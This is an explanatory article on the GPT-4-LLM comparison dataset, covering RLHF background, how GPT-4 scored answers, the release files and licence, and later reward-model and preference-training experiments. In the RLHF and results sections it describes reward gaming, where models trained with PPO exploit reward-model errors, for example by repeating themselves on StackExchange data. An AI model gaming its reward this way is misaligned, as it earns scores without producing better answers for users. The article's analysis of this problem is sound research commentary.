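# The GPT-4-LLM comparison data: model answers ranked by GPT-4 for training reward models

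## What is the comparison data, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The GPT-4-LLM comparison data is a collection of ranked language model answers that five researchers at Microsoft published on 6 April 2023. For each instruction, it contains answers from different models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, ranked the answers by quality by scoring them from 1 to 10, without any human ratings. The researchers wanted to help groups without money for human raters train a reward model, which steers a language model in training towards the answers people are likely to prefer.

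*Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an eight-page paper with only a few paragraphs on the comparison data. Most of the paper, including its best-known result, is instead about using GPT-4 to write example answers for smaller models to imitate. Peng, Li and colleagues marked the paper as work in progress and have not revised it since the first version.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

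A language model fresh from pretraining can only continue a text. In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) asked such a model for five science fiction books to read next, and it produced a first-person confession about procrastinating. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for turning such a model into an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used a three-step version of RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and most later work copied that version.

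Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all.

The next step is to train a reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better), so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The gap between two answers' numbers reflects the odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this step is needed because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, though people can say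 which of two answers they like better.

Last comes reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that its scores go up. The quantity it maximises is

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to it after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a fine for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its size. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a model that chases the score too hard learns to exploit the reward model's errors. This last step needs prompts but no new human labels. The human judgment is all in the reward model by then.

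The two later steps made a large difference. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model whose training had stopped after supervised fine-tuning in about 73% of comparisons. The later steps also required human labellers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which matters when judging how well a machine reproduces "human preferences".

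### Why the open projects stopped after fine-tuning

In February 2023, Meta gave academic researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of capable language models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Within weeks, several groups had built cheap ChatGPT-style assistants from them.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 tasks written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, to generate 52,000 more, with answers. The Microsoft team later reused these Alpaca instructions. Generating them cost less than $500, and fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100. Databricks, a data company, then used the Alpaca data to fine-tune a two-year-old model with 6 billion parameters in 30 minutes on one machine, and named the result Dolly. Students and academics at five universities made LMSYS's *Vicuna*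 (2023) by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Training its larger version cost around $300.

All three use only supervised fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues blame "the high cost of labeling comparison data", which is believable because a project with a budget of $600 could not afford to hire 40 contractors. It could not easily use someone else's labels either. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that RLHF usually requires tens of thousands of human labels or more, and that these labels often stay private.

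The Microsoft team's explanation is cost, but none of the three projects gave that reason in its own announcement. The announcements suggest another reason, that the builders thought their models were doing well enough without the later steps. Conover and colleagues guessed that much of ChatGPT's quality might come from a focused set of instruction data. Taori and colleagues had five of the project's own students compare Alpaca blind with text-davinci-003, and found them level, at 90 wins to 89. Cheap comparison data would remove the obstacle of cost, but a team that believed such results would still have little reason to use it, at least until someone showed that a reward model trained on it improved a model.

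### AI feedback and its forerunner

The idea of having a language model do the labelling was already a few months old when the GPT-4-LLM data was released. In this approach, which researchers call AI feedback, a model instead of a person chooses the better answer, and the rest of the RLHF procedure stays the same. Its forerunner is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022.

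Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without evasive stock phrases. They first had a model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticise its own answers using a written principle and rewrite them, and they fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. To collect AI feedback, they had the fine-tuned model produce two answers to each prompt, then gave both to a separate language model as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. They used the probabilities that the separate model assigned to options A and B as the label, which preserved how close each choice was.

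The procedure yielded 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined these with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by crowd workers, trained one reward model on both sets and ran reinforcement learning against it. Crowd workers then judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with human harmlessness labels. This test was somewhat biased towards the AI labels, because the evaluators were told to prefer non-evasive answers, while the workers who produced the older human labels had tended to reward evasive ones.

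AI feedback was meant to do more than save money. It lets a developer change the objective by rewriting a principle and relabeling everything, without going back to the crowd workers. A short list of principles is also easier to inspect than a hundred thousand individual votes. But Bai and colleagues warned that automating the decisions further may obscure how they are made.

In the best-known earlier work, Anthropic used a model to judge only harmlessness and kept people for judging helpfulness. Peng and colleagues at Microsoft went further by having GPT-4 rate the general quality of answers, which is much closer to helpfulness. The GPT-4-LLM comparisons contain no human labels.

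A developer who replaces human labels with AI labels roughly accepts more bias in return for less noise. Manning, the publisher of a textbook that covers AI feedback, describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as the reverse. Noise is random disagreement that averages out over many labels, while bias is consistent error in one direction, which collecting more labels doesn't remove.

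### The stated case for GPT-4 as judge

Peng and colleagues justify their choice of GPT-4 as the judge in one sentence, writing that recent studies show it can identify and fix its own mistakes and accurately judge the quality of responses. The four papers they cite support a weaker claim.

Two of these papers appeared before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Constitutional AI* tested only Anthropic's own models. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, and they expected models above 52 billion parameters to rival reward models trained on human labels. That is a reason for optimism about GPT-4, but it is an extrapolation. *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023), which four of the five Microsoft researchers also co-wrote, describes a system that revises the prompts of models such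 as ChatGPT using feedback from automatic scoring functions, such as a score for factual accuracy. This doesn't show whether a model can grade answers unaided.

The third paper gives partly contrary evidence. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, had gpt-3.5-turbo criticise and rewrite its own answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. Its accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 78% to 85%. But the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the known correct one, and a judge of open-ended answers never gets that help. The November 2023 version of the paper reports that without this help, the model tended to find fault with correct answers, and did no better than a plain prompt on half of the benchmarks and worse on the others.

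Of the four papers, only *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 wrote an answer, commented on it and revised it using the comments. In the May 2023 version of the paper, the preference score of its dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its score on maths problems barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gains in maths to the models' inability to detect whether an answer contains an error. They also compared GPT-4's preferences with people's on three tasks and report correlations of 68%, 71% and 82%. These correlations are the only direct evidence in the four papers on GPT-4 as a judge of quality. The evidence is decent, but it comes from narrow tasks such as inventing acronyms, and "accurately" somewhat overstates what it shows.

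The Vicuna project set a closer precedent a week before the Microsoft release. LMSYS had GPT-4 score chatbots' answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale and found the scores fairly consistent. The team also called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths. Peng and colleagues borrowed this method for some of their own evaluations but do not mention the warning.

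In hindsight, the decision to rely on GPT-4 looks better supported than it was by the sources cited for it. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that synthetic data became useful for this kind of training with the arrival of GPT-4-class models, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo was too unreliable for the job. That judgment is about the field as a whole and doesn't establish how good these particular labels are.

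### The four parts of the release

The comparison data is one of four datasets that the team put out together, under a licence that allows only non-commercial research:

- English answers: GPT-4 answered each of the 52,000 Alpaca instructions once, in place of text-davinci-003.
- Chinese answers: ChatGPT translated the same instructions into Chinese, and GPT-4 answered them in Chinese.
- Comparison data: GPT-4 scored answers written by itself, by GPT-3.5 and by OPT-IML, an open model from Meta trained to follow instructions.
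- Answers on Unnatural Instructions, an older set of machine-written tasks: the team used GPT-4's answers here to measure how far smaller models fell short of it. The paper speaks of a core set of 68,000 tasks, while the released file holds 9,000.

The English and Chinese answers are for supervised fine-tuning, a step of RLHF that Alpaca, Vicuna and Dolly had already shown to be cheap. The comparison data is for training a reward model, which those projects had skipped. Peng and colleagues left reinforcement learning itself for later work.

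### The evaluation by crowd workers

The paper's best-known result compares two fine-tuned LLaMA models, one trained on GPT-4's English answers and the other, Alpaca, trained on text-davinci-003's answers to the same instructions. Peng and colleagues kept Alpaca's training schedule, so the models differ essentially only in the source of their training answers. They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, both models' replies to 252 new instructions like those users might give.

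For helpfulness, the model trained on GPT-4's answers received 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca received 19.74%; the rest were ties. For honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, and Alpaca received slightly more votes than the GPT-4-trained model on both. GPT-4's training answers also tended to be longer than those of text-davinci-003, and Peng and colleagues report no control for length, so length may explain some of the helpfulness votes.

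The finding is good evidence that GPT-4's answers were better examples to imitate than its predecessor's, but it is not evidence about GPT-4's scores. Neither model was trained with a reward model, so the comparison data had no effect on the vote.

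## How were the comparisons made, and what do the files contain?

The Microsoft team documented in detail how GPT-4 answered the Alpaca instructions. They wrote very little about the scoring or about GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, the other two models whose answers GPT-4 scored.

### Where the three answers came from

Peng and colleagues put each instruction into a prompt template that begins "Below is an instruction that describes a task" and asks for a suitable response. Some Alpaca instructions come with an input, such as a passage to edit, and for these they used a second version of the template with a slot for the input. They sent the filled template to GPT-4 as a single user message.

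They set the temperature to 1.0, top-p to 1.0 and the maximum length to 512 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A temperature below 1.0 would make likely tokens even likelier, and a top-p below 1.0 would exclude the least likely ones. With both at 1.0, the software uses GPT-4's probabilities unchanged, so a second run could have given a better or worse answer. The length limit cuts answers off at roughly 380 English words.

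These are the settings for the English answers in the release. Peng and colleagues don't mention generating GPT-4 answers again for the comparisons, so they presumably reused these.

The GPT-3.5 answers are probably reused too. When Peng and colleagues describe the Alpaca dataset, they use "GPT-3.5" to mean text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's original answers, and they call OpenAI's chat model ChatGPT. They already had a text-davinci-003 answer to every instruction and had little reason to pay for new ones, but they don't state that GPT-4 scored these answers. If it did, the two OpenAI models answered under different conditions, because text-davinci-003 wrote its answers while generating the tasks, whereas GPT-4 was given finished tasks.

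Alpaca has no answers from OPT-IML, so the team must have obtained them separately. Meta made OPT-IML by fine-tuning its OPT models on a large collection of existing research tasks. Peng and colleagues don't give the size of the OPT-IML model they used, or its prompt and sampling settings. Those details would help a user guess how hard the comparisons are, because a judge can easily mark down answers from a small, weak model.

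### How GPT-4 scored them

GPT-4 rated its own answer from 1 to 10, and it also compared and rated the answers from all three source models. Peng and colleagues don't explain how the two sets of ratings relate. The joint ratings are probably the ones that matter for training a reward model, because a preference pair needs scores for both answers.

Joint rating also takes fewer requests. One request in which GPT-4 rates three answers can produce three preference pairs, while asking about two answers at a time would take three requests.

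Peng and colleagues don't report the prompt they used for the ratings, the order in which they gave GPT-4 the answers, the temperature, how many times GPT-4 rated each answer, or whether they told it which model wrote each one. The paper's appendix contains only the form that crowd workers filled in for the separate evaluation of fine-tuned models. The prompt may have resembled the one from the Vicuna project, whose scoring method the team used elsewhere in the paper, but that is a guess.

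"Instruction Tuning with GPT-4" reports no human check of the scores, such as having people score a sample of the comparison data to see whether they agreed with GPT-4.

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a later Microsoft paper that also used GPT-4 to grade answers, gives fuller documentation, including the whole grading prompt. GPT-4 saw one answer at a time, wrote a one-sentence evaluation and gave a score from 0 to 9. The researchers repeated this three times per answer and averaged the scores. They had dropped an earlier prompt that showed two answers together, because swapping the order of the answers often changed which one GPT-4 preferred.

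Their prompt also defines a better answer as one that is more helpful, more precise, more concise, grammatical, kinder and free of rudeness. Any of these criteria can change a ranking; a judge that favors concision, for example, will mark down a long answer that another judge would call thorough. Without the prompt used for the comparison data, a user can't tell whether Peng and colleagues defined "quality" for GPT-4.

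### From scores to preference pairs

Peng and colleagues turn the scores into preference pairs to train the reward model. They write each pair as (y_l, y_h), where y_l is the answer with the lower score and y_h the one with the higher score. K answers give at most K(K−1)/2 pairs, so three answers give at most three. Tied answers don't form a pair, so scores of 8, 8 and 3 give two pairs, and scores of 8, 8 and 8 give none.

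If GPT-4 scored answers to all 52,000 Alpaca instructions, the data could contain at most 156,000 pairs. The human rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model contain more, at least 198,000 pairs before removing any ties, because they cover 33,000 prompts with at least six pairs each.

The three pairs from one instruction all depend on the same three scores, so their labels are not independent. If GPT-4 mistakenly gives the best answer a 2 instead of a 9, placing it below the other two, both pairs that include it get the wrong label. Separate comparisons can also reveal inconsistent judgments, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores can't, because three numbers always have a consistent order.

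Users don't have to keep every pair. Santacroce and colleagues paired only the top-scoring answer with each of the others, which gives two pairs for three answers and drops the comparison between the second and third. They did this because one of their methods trains a single network both to score answers and to imitate the better answer in each pair. Including the dropped pair would have trained the network to imitate the second-best answer too.

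### The training loss

To turn the reward model's numbers for two answers, r(x, y_h) and r(x, y_l), into a prediction, researchers use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They assume that the judge prefers y_h to y_l with probability

σ( r(x, y_h) − r(x, y_l) )

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger gap in favour of y_h brings it closer to 1. Training should make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That is the same as making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

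loss = −log σ( r(x, y_h) − r(x, y_l) )

In an invented example, GPT-4 gives three answers scores of 9, 7 and 3, and a partly trained reward model scores the same answers 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Pair, by GPT-4's scores | Gap in reward | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 over 7 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 9 over 3 | 1.5 − (−1.0) = 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 |
| 7 over 3 | 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |

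The mean loss is 0.198. A reward model that gave all three answers the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so this one has learned something about the ranking. If it reversed the order, giving −1.0 to the best answer and 1.5 to the worst, its mean loss would be 1.865.

Peng and colleagues omit the minus sign from this formula, writing that training minimises log σ( r(x, y_h) − r(x, y_l) ). This would teach the reward model to score worse answers higher. In the example, the printed formula gives −0.198 for the model with the right order and −1.865 for the model with the order reversed, so minimising it would favour the reversed model. Training would then keep widening the gap, because the logarithm falls without limit as the worse answer's reward rises further above the better answer's.

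The missing minus sign is almost certainly an error in the write-up and not in the code, since the trained reward model ranked answers in broadly the same order as GPT-4. Santacroce and colleagues give the same loss with the minus sign. Implementations based on the original paper need to add it.

### The size of the score gap has no effect

GPT-4's scores determine which answer in a pair is y_h, but the loss does not use the scores themselves. If GPT-4 had scored the three answers 10, 2 and 1, or 6, 5 and 4, every number in the table would be the same. Three excellent answers scored 10, 9 and 8 are also paired in the same way as three poor ones scored 3, 2 and 1, so the reward model does not learn that the first set is better than the second.

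The differences between the losses in the table come from the reward model's own outputs. Training pushes the two rewards in a pair apart with a strength equal to 1 minus the predicted probability. This is 0.269 for the pair that GPT-4 scored 9 and 7 and 0.076 for the pair it scored 9 and 3, so the push is strongest for the two answers that GPT-4 considered closest in quality.

Peng and colleagues call reward modelling a regression task. In an ordinary regression, the model would learn to predict GPT-4's scores, so the size of the gaps between them would affect training. Training could also keep the pairs but subtract a margin inside the sigmoid that grows with the score gap, so that the rewards for answers scored 9 and 3 must end up further apart than those for answers scored 9 and 7. The probability labels in Constitutional AI kept similar information about how strongly one answer was preferred.

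Keeping only the order of the three answers to an instruction, and discarding the gaps between their scores, avoids one problem. GPT-4 may grade some tasks more generously than others, so that a 7 for a poem and a 7 for code don't mean the same thing. Training on many examples can also recover some of the lost information, because if GPT-4's close calls go different ways on similar prompts, the reward model does best by predicting a small gap. But any one pair scored 8 and 7 still counts as a definite preference, even if GPT-4 would have reversed it on a second try.

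### The two versions of the file

In the first release, on 6 April 2023, Peng and colleagues published the comparisons as a JSON file, a common text format for structured data, under the misspelled name comparision_data.json. They documented three fields:

- user_input: the prompt given to the models.
- completion_a: the answer that GPT-4 ranked higher.
- completion_b: a different answer with a lower score.

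Each record in this format is already a preference pair, with the preferred answer always in completion_a. That suits reward model training, but anyone using the file to test a judge has to shuffle the two answers first, or a judge that always picks the first one will be right every time. The documentation lists no field for the scores or source models, so a user relying on the documentation could not separate narrow preferences from clear ones or count how often GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

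An update on 15 April added the missing data. Peng and colleagues write in the repository's news log that it includes three model responses and GPT-4's evaluation scores. The download link now leads to comparison_data_v2.json. With three scored answers per instruction, users can choose how to pair them, leave out pairs with close scores, add a margin or train on the scores directly.

However, the team did not update the field descriptions. The documentation beside the new link still lists user_input, completion_a and completion_b. Those fields cover two answers and no scores, so they cannot hold what the update added. It is safer to check the file's actual structure before writing code for it.

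The documentation is unlikely to improve. As of March 2026, the repository's last change was on 11 June 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of open-source projects.

There are also few published figures on the size of the data. In the paper, Peng and colleagues include a chart captioned "The distribution of comparison data" but don't discuss it. Their text doesn't give the number of comparisons, the share of ties or the average score for any source model. The repository takes up 82.7 MB, but that includes all four datasets and other material. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduces a Chinese preference dataset, lists GPT-4-LLM at 52,000 in a table of earlier preference datasets. This is exactly the number of Alpaca instructions, so it is probably a count of instructions, not preference pairs.

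### Licence and terms of use

The code and the data are under different terms. The code is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. GitHub shows this licence for the whole repository, so readers could mistakenly assume it covers the data too.

Peng and colleagues released the data under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. They add that the data is for research only and that nobody should use models trained on it outside research. This is stricter than the licence, so a hobbyist who trained a free chatbot on the comparisons might meet the non-commercial condition and still go against the team's stated wishes.

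OpenAI's conditions also apply, because GPT-4 produced the scores and OpenAI's models wrote most of the answers. Peng and colleagues state on the project page that use of the data is subject to OpenAI's terms of use. Those terms forbid using the outputs of OpenAI's models to develop competing models, which the Stanford team gave as one of its reasons for barring commercial use of Alpaca. It is less clear how far the terms bind someone who downloads the file without an agreement with OpenAI.

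The restrictions make the cheap labels much less appealing to companies, because a firm that wants to sell an assistant can't safely train its reward model on the comparison data. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia make this point more generally about preference data distilled from GPT-4 and similar models. They released their own open dataset for training reward models.

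## What happened when reward models were trained on it?

The Microsoft team trained one reward model on the comparison data and used it to choose between finished answers. Later groups used the data to train language models. The reward models predicted GPT-4's rankings very accurately, but the language models' answers improved only slightly and unevenly.

### The Microsoft team's reranking test

Peng and colleagues built their reward model from Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT language model. They tested it on LLaMA-GPT4, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's English answers. LLaMA-GPT4 answered each of the Vicuna project's 80 questions five times, and the reward model ranked each set of five answers. The team then grouped the answers by rank, which gave five groups of 80.

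GPT-4 then compared each group with ChatGPT's answers and with its own. It gave both answers to a question a score from 1 to 10, so each side could earn up to 800 points. The relative score is the group's total divided by the opponent's. Peng and colleagues also scored a baseline, for which LLaMA-GPT4 answered each question only once:

| LLaMA-GPT4's answers | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
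| One answer per question | 609 to 666 (91%) | 606 to 726 (83%) |
| Top-ranked of five | 624 to 667 (94%) | 631 to 722 (87%) |

GPT-4's scores ranked the five groups in the same order as the reward model's did. A random order would match one time in 120, so the reward model had evidently learned something about which answers GPT-4 scores highly. It couldn't have produced this match just by recognising which model wrote an answer, because LLaMA-GPT4 wrote the answers in all five groups.

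The improvement was small. The top-ranked answers scored 15 points more than the baseline against ChatGPT and 25 more against GPT-4, or 0.2 and 0.3 points per question on a ten-point scale. Vicuna, a model almost twice the size, did better, with 99% against ChatGPT and 89% against GPT-4.

The test is also circular, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels that the reward model learned from and judged the reward model's choices. A good result shows that the reward model learned GPT-4's preferences, but not whether people share them. The paper's main text reports no accuracy on held-out comparisons, no measure of agreement with human raters, and no comparison with a simple rule such as always choosing the longest answer.

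Peng and colleagues say on their project page that the reward model was effective in improving LLaMA's performance. But reranking doesn't change the language model, so it has to generate five answers each time, and the software discards four. Reinforcement learning, which the team left for later, could have built the improvement into the model.

### How well reward models predicted GPT-4's rankings

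Santacroce and colleagues ran PPO on this data in September 2023 and believed they were the first to do so. They used the language models Llama 7B and OPT 1.3B, and repeated the experiment on other preference datasets.

Their reward models picked the answer that GPT-4 had scored higher in 92.5% to 95.4% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 77% to 86% on a mixture of open assistant datasets, but only 69% on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and 64% on StackExchange answers ranked by users' votes. Model size made little difference on the GPT-4 data. A separate reward model built from OPT 1.3B reached 92.9%, and one built from Llama 7B reached 93.5%.

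Santacroce and colleagues left out comparisons between the second- and third-best answers, so the accuracy doesn't cover them. It measures only agreement with GPT-4's rankings, which were probably easy to predict because the three source models were so unequal.

### What reinforcement learning added

Standard PPO keeps four models in memory: the model in training, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a critic that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. Santacroce and colleagues wanted to reduce the memory this takes, and compared two main variants:

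- LoRA-PPO keeps all four models but trains only small sets of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), on the model in training and the critic.
- Hydra-PPO uses one network for all four jobs, with one output for writing text and another for scoring it, and switches sets of added weights on and off as needed.

LoRA-PPO and Hydra-PPO also started from different models, the first from an ordinary fine-tuned model and the second from the network trained both to imitate answers and to score them.

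GPT-4 graded each method's answers to 500 held-out prompts. The researchers used the grades to calculate an expected win rate, a method's average share of wins against the other methods, counting a tie as half a win. For Llama 7B on the GPT-4 data, supervised fine-tuning scored 48.2%, LoRA-PPO 48.8% and Hydra-PPO 54.1%. Hydra-PPO gained almost six points over its own starting model, which scored 48.5%, while LoRA-PPO gained less than one point.

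The published results for OPT 1.3B contradict each other. For the GPT-4 data, the summary table gives 45.7% for supervised fine-tuning, 59.5% for LoRA-PPO and 50.2% for Hydra-PPO, but the head-to-head results for the same models and data work out to 52.5%, 53.7% and 54.5%. The summary table lists those same three numbers under the open assistant data, so its two column headings are probably swapped. A separate comparison in the paper's appendix also shows LoRA-PPO doing much better on the assistant data than on the GPT-4 data. If the headings are swapped, LoRA-PPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-4 data was about one point rather than fourteen.

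High reward model accuracy didn't lead to large gains, as the Llama 7B results across all four datasets show:

| Dataset | Accuracy of separate reward model | Win rate before and after LoRA-PPO | Win rate before and after Hydra-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-LLM | 93.5% | 48.2% → 48.8% | 48.5% → 54.1% |
| Open assistant data | 76.8% | 48.4% → 49.0% | 49.7% → 51.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 69.3% | 46.0% → 55.5% | 42.6% → 61.6% |
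| StackExchange | 63.9% | 51.7% → 49.4% | 53.2% → 55.4% |

PPO helped most on the summaries, where the reward model misranked almost a third of the pairs. Santacroce and colleagues call their GPT-4-LLM runs the most consistent and well behaved, but consistent training does not necessarily improve the answers.

The Hydra-PPO paper suggests that Hydra-PPO did better on Llama because its reward model was more accurate. This fits the GPT-4 data, where the Hydra reward model reached 95.4% accuracy. But on the summaries, the two reward models' accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other and Hydra-PPO still gained twice as much, so the cause may be something else in the method.

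In the appendix, LoRA-PPO beat a Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA by 53.0% to 35.2% on the GPT-4 data, but this advantage seems to come from full fine-tuning, with PPO adding little. LoRA-PPO started from a model with all its weights fine-tuned, and it only matched that model's performance.

### Why the reward model and GPT-4 disagreed

Santacroce and colleagues also had each reward model compare the answers written before and after PPO. On the GPT-4 data, the reward models rated the answers written after PPO far more favourably than GPT-4 did. Each cell in this table gives the share of wins for the model after PPO, then the share for its starting model. The rest are ties.

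| Language model and method | Judged by the reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, LoRA-PPO | 82.6% to 13.6% | 43.4% to 43.6% |
| Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO | 69.2% to 27.8% | 49.2% to 38.8% |
| OPT 1.3B, LoRA-PPO | 70.2% to 19.4% | 44.0% to 41.2% |
| OPT 1.3B, Hydra-PPO | 86.6% to 13.4% | 56.6% to 37.8% |

With 500 prompts, chance alone can produce a gap of about eight points between two equally good models. In GPT-4's evaluation, both Hydra-PPO models improved on their starting points, but neither LoRA-PPO model clearly did. In the first row, PPO successfully optimised the reward, raising it on most prompts, but GPT-4's evaluation showed no improvement.

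This can happen even when a reward model ranks 93.5% of held-out pairs correctly. Its scores combine answer quality and error. PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or overrated. How much of the gain in score reflects better answers depends on how much the answers differ in quality.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that quality and the reward model's error are independent and both follow bell curves, and that the error has a standard deviation of 1. Across answers from very unequal source models, quality might have a standard deviation of 4. The reward model would then rank about 92% of pairs correctly, and on average about 94% of a difference in reward would reflect quality. Across several answers by one language model, quality might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The same reward model would then rank about 65% of pairs correctly,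 and on average only 20% of a difference in reward would reflect quality.

PPO works under the second set of conditions, because it chooses among the answers that one model might give. The Microsoft reranking test did too, which may be why the groups came out in the right order but with such small differences between them. PPO can also do worse than the example suggests, because as training goes on the model may write answers unlike any in the comparison data, and the reward model's errors can be larger on those answers. The penalty for drifting from the starting point limits this but doesn't prevent it. The researchers also kept the version of each model that earned the highest average reward without obviously diverging, and that choice favours overrated answers too.

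Santacroce and colleagues report that PPO exploited the reward model's flaws on StackExchange, where models learned to repeat themselves. They don't report this for the GPT-4 data, where some of the disagreement between the reward model and GPT-4 may have other causes. A win rate measures how often one answer scores higher but not by how much, so a slight rise in reward on most prompts could produce an 82.6% win rate even if GPT-4 rated the answers as equally good. GPT-4 may also have applied different standards when it graded these answers, because the grading prompt may have differed from the unpublished prompt used for the original scores. Without human ratings or the size of the reward gains, it is impossible to say how much each cause contributed.

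### Adding the data to human preferences

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), mostly at the Chinese company Tencent, used the comparison data as part of the training data for a general reward model. They wanted to adapt reward models to particular fields without making them worse at judging answers in general. They compared two training sets. The smaller contained only Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, about 91,000 pairs labelled by people. The larger added the GPT-4-LLM data and WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human-rated pairs of answers to questions.

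Cheng and colleagues added GPT-4-LLM and WebGPT together to the training data for a LLaMA-based reward model. With the larger set, the model learned more slowly but became slightly more accurate on held-out Helpful and Harmless pairs. The GPT-4 labels therefore did not visibly reduce its agreement with people, though the small improvement could have come from either dataset.

They then trained the reward models further on preferences for four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. ChatGPT had written the answers while playing a practitioner of each field, and the right choice was the answer written for the field in question. Average accuracy was 77.9% with no general training first, 83.1% after training on Helpful and Harmless alone, and 82.2% after training on all three datasets. Although the reward model trained on all three was about one point less accurate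 on the specialised task, it kept more of its accuracy on Helpful and Harmless.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a reward model built from Alpaca did worse than one built from plain LLaMA, especially when trained on all three datasets. They suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to text-davinci-003's answers. Those answers respond to the same 52,000 instructions as the GPT-4 comparison data, so an Alpaca-style model may be a poor base for a reward model trained on that data.

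### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, later trained language models on the GPT-4-LLM data without a reward model. They call the dataset Alpaca Comparison, but they cite the Microsoft paper and describe 52,000 Alpaca instructions with several models' answers, scored by GPT-4. They also name text-davinci-003 as one of the source models, which supports reading "GPT-3.5" in the release as that model. Cheng and colleagues' paper cites ChatGPT for it instead, so the point isn't settled.

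They mainly compared their own method, ROPO, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. ROPO is meant to cope better with wrong labels. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the model's predictions and removes the 20% of pairs that fit worst. The model then writes new answers to the prompts from the removed pairs, and ROPO uses these as the worse answers in new pairs.

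To test this, Liang and colleagues reversed the labels on 0%, 20% or 40% of the pairs. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003. The win rates on the GPT-4-LLM data were:

| Base model | Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B | ROPO | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
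| Llama-2-7B | DPO | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | ROPO | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% |

With 40% of the labels wrong, DPO on Mistral lost only four points on the GPT-4 comparisons, but more than thirteen on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4's preferences may follow a pattern clear enough for a model to learn despite many wrong labels. Or the labels may never have contributed much, since the researchers had already fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and that step may account for most of the win rate. They don't report how the fine-tuned models scored before preference training, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

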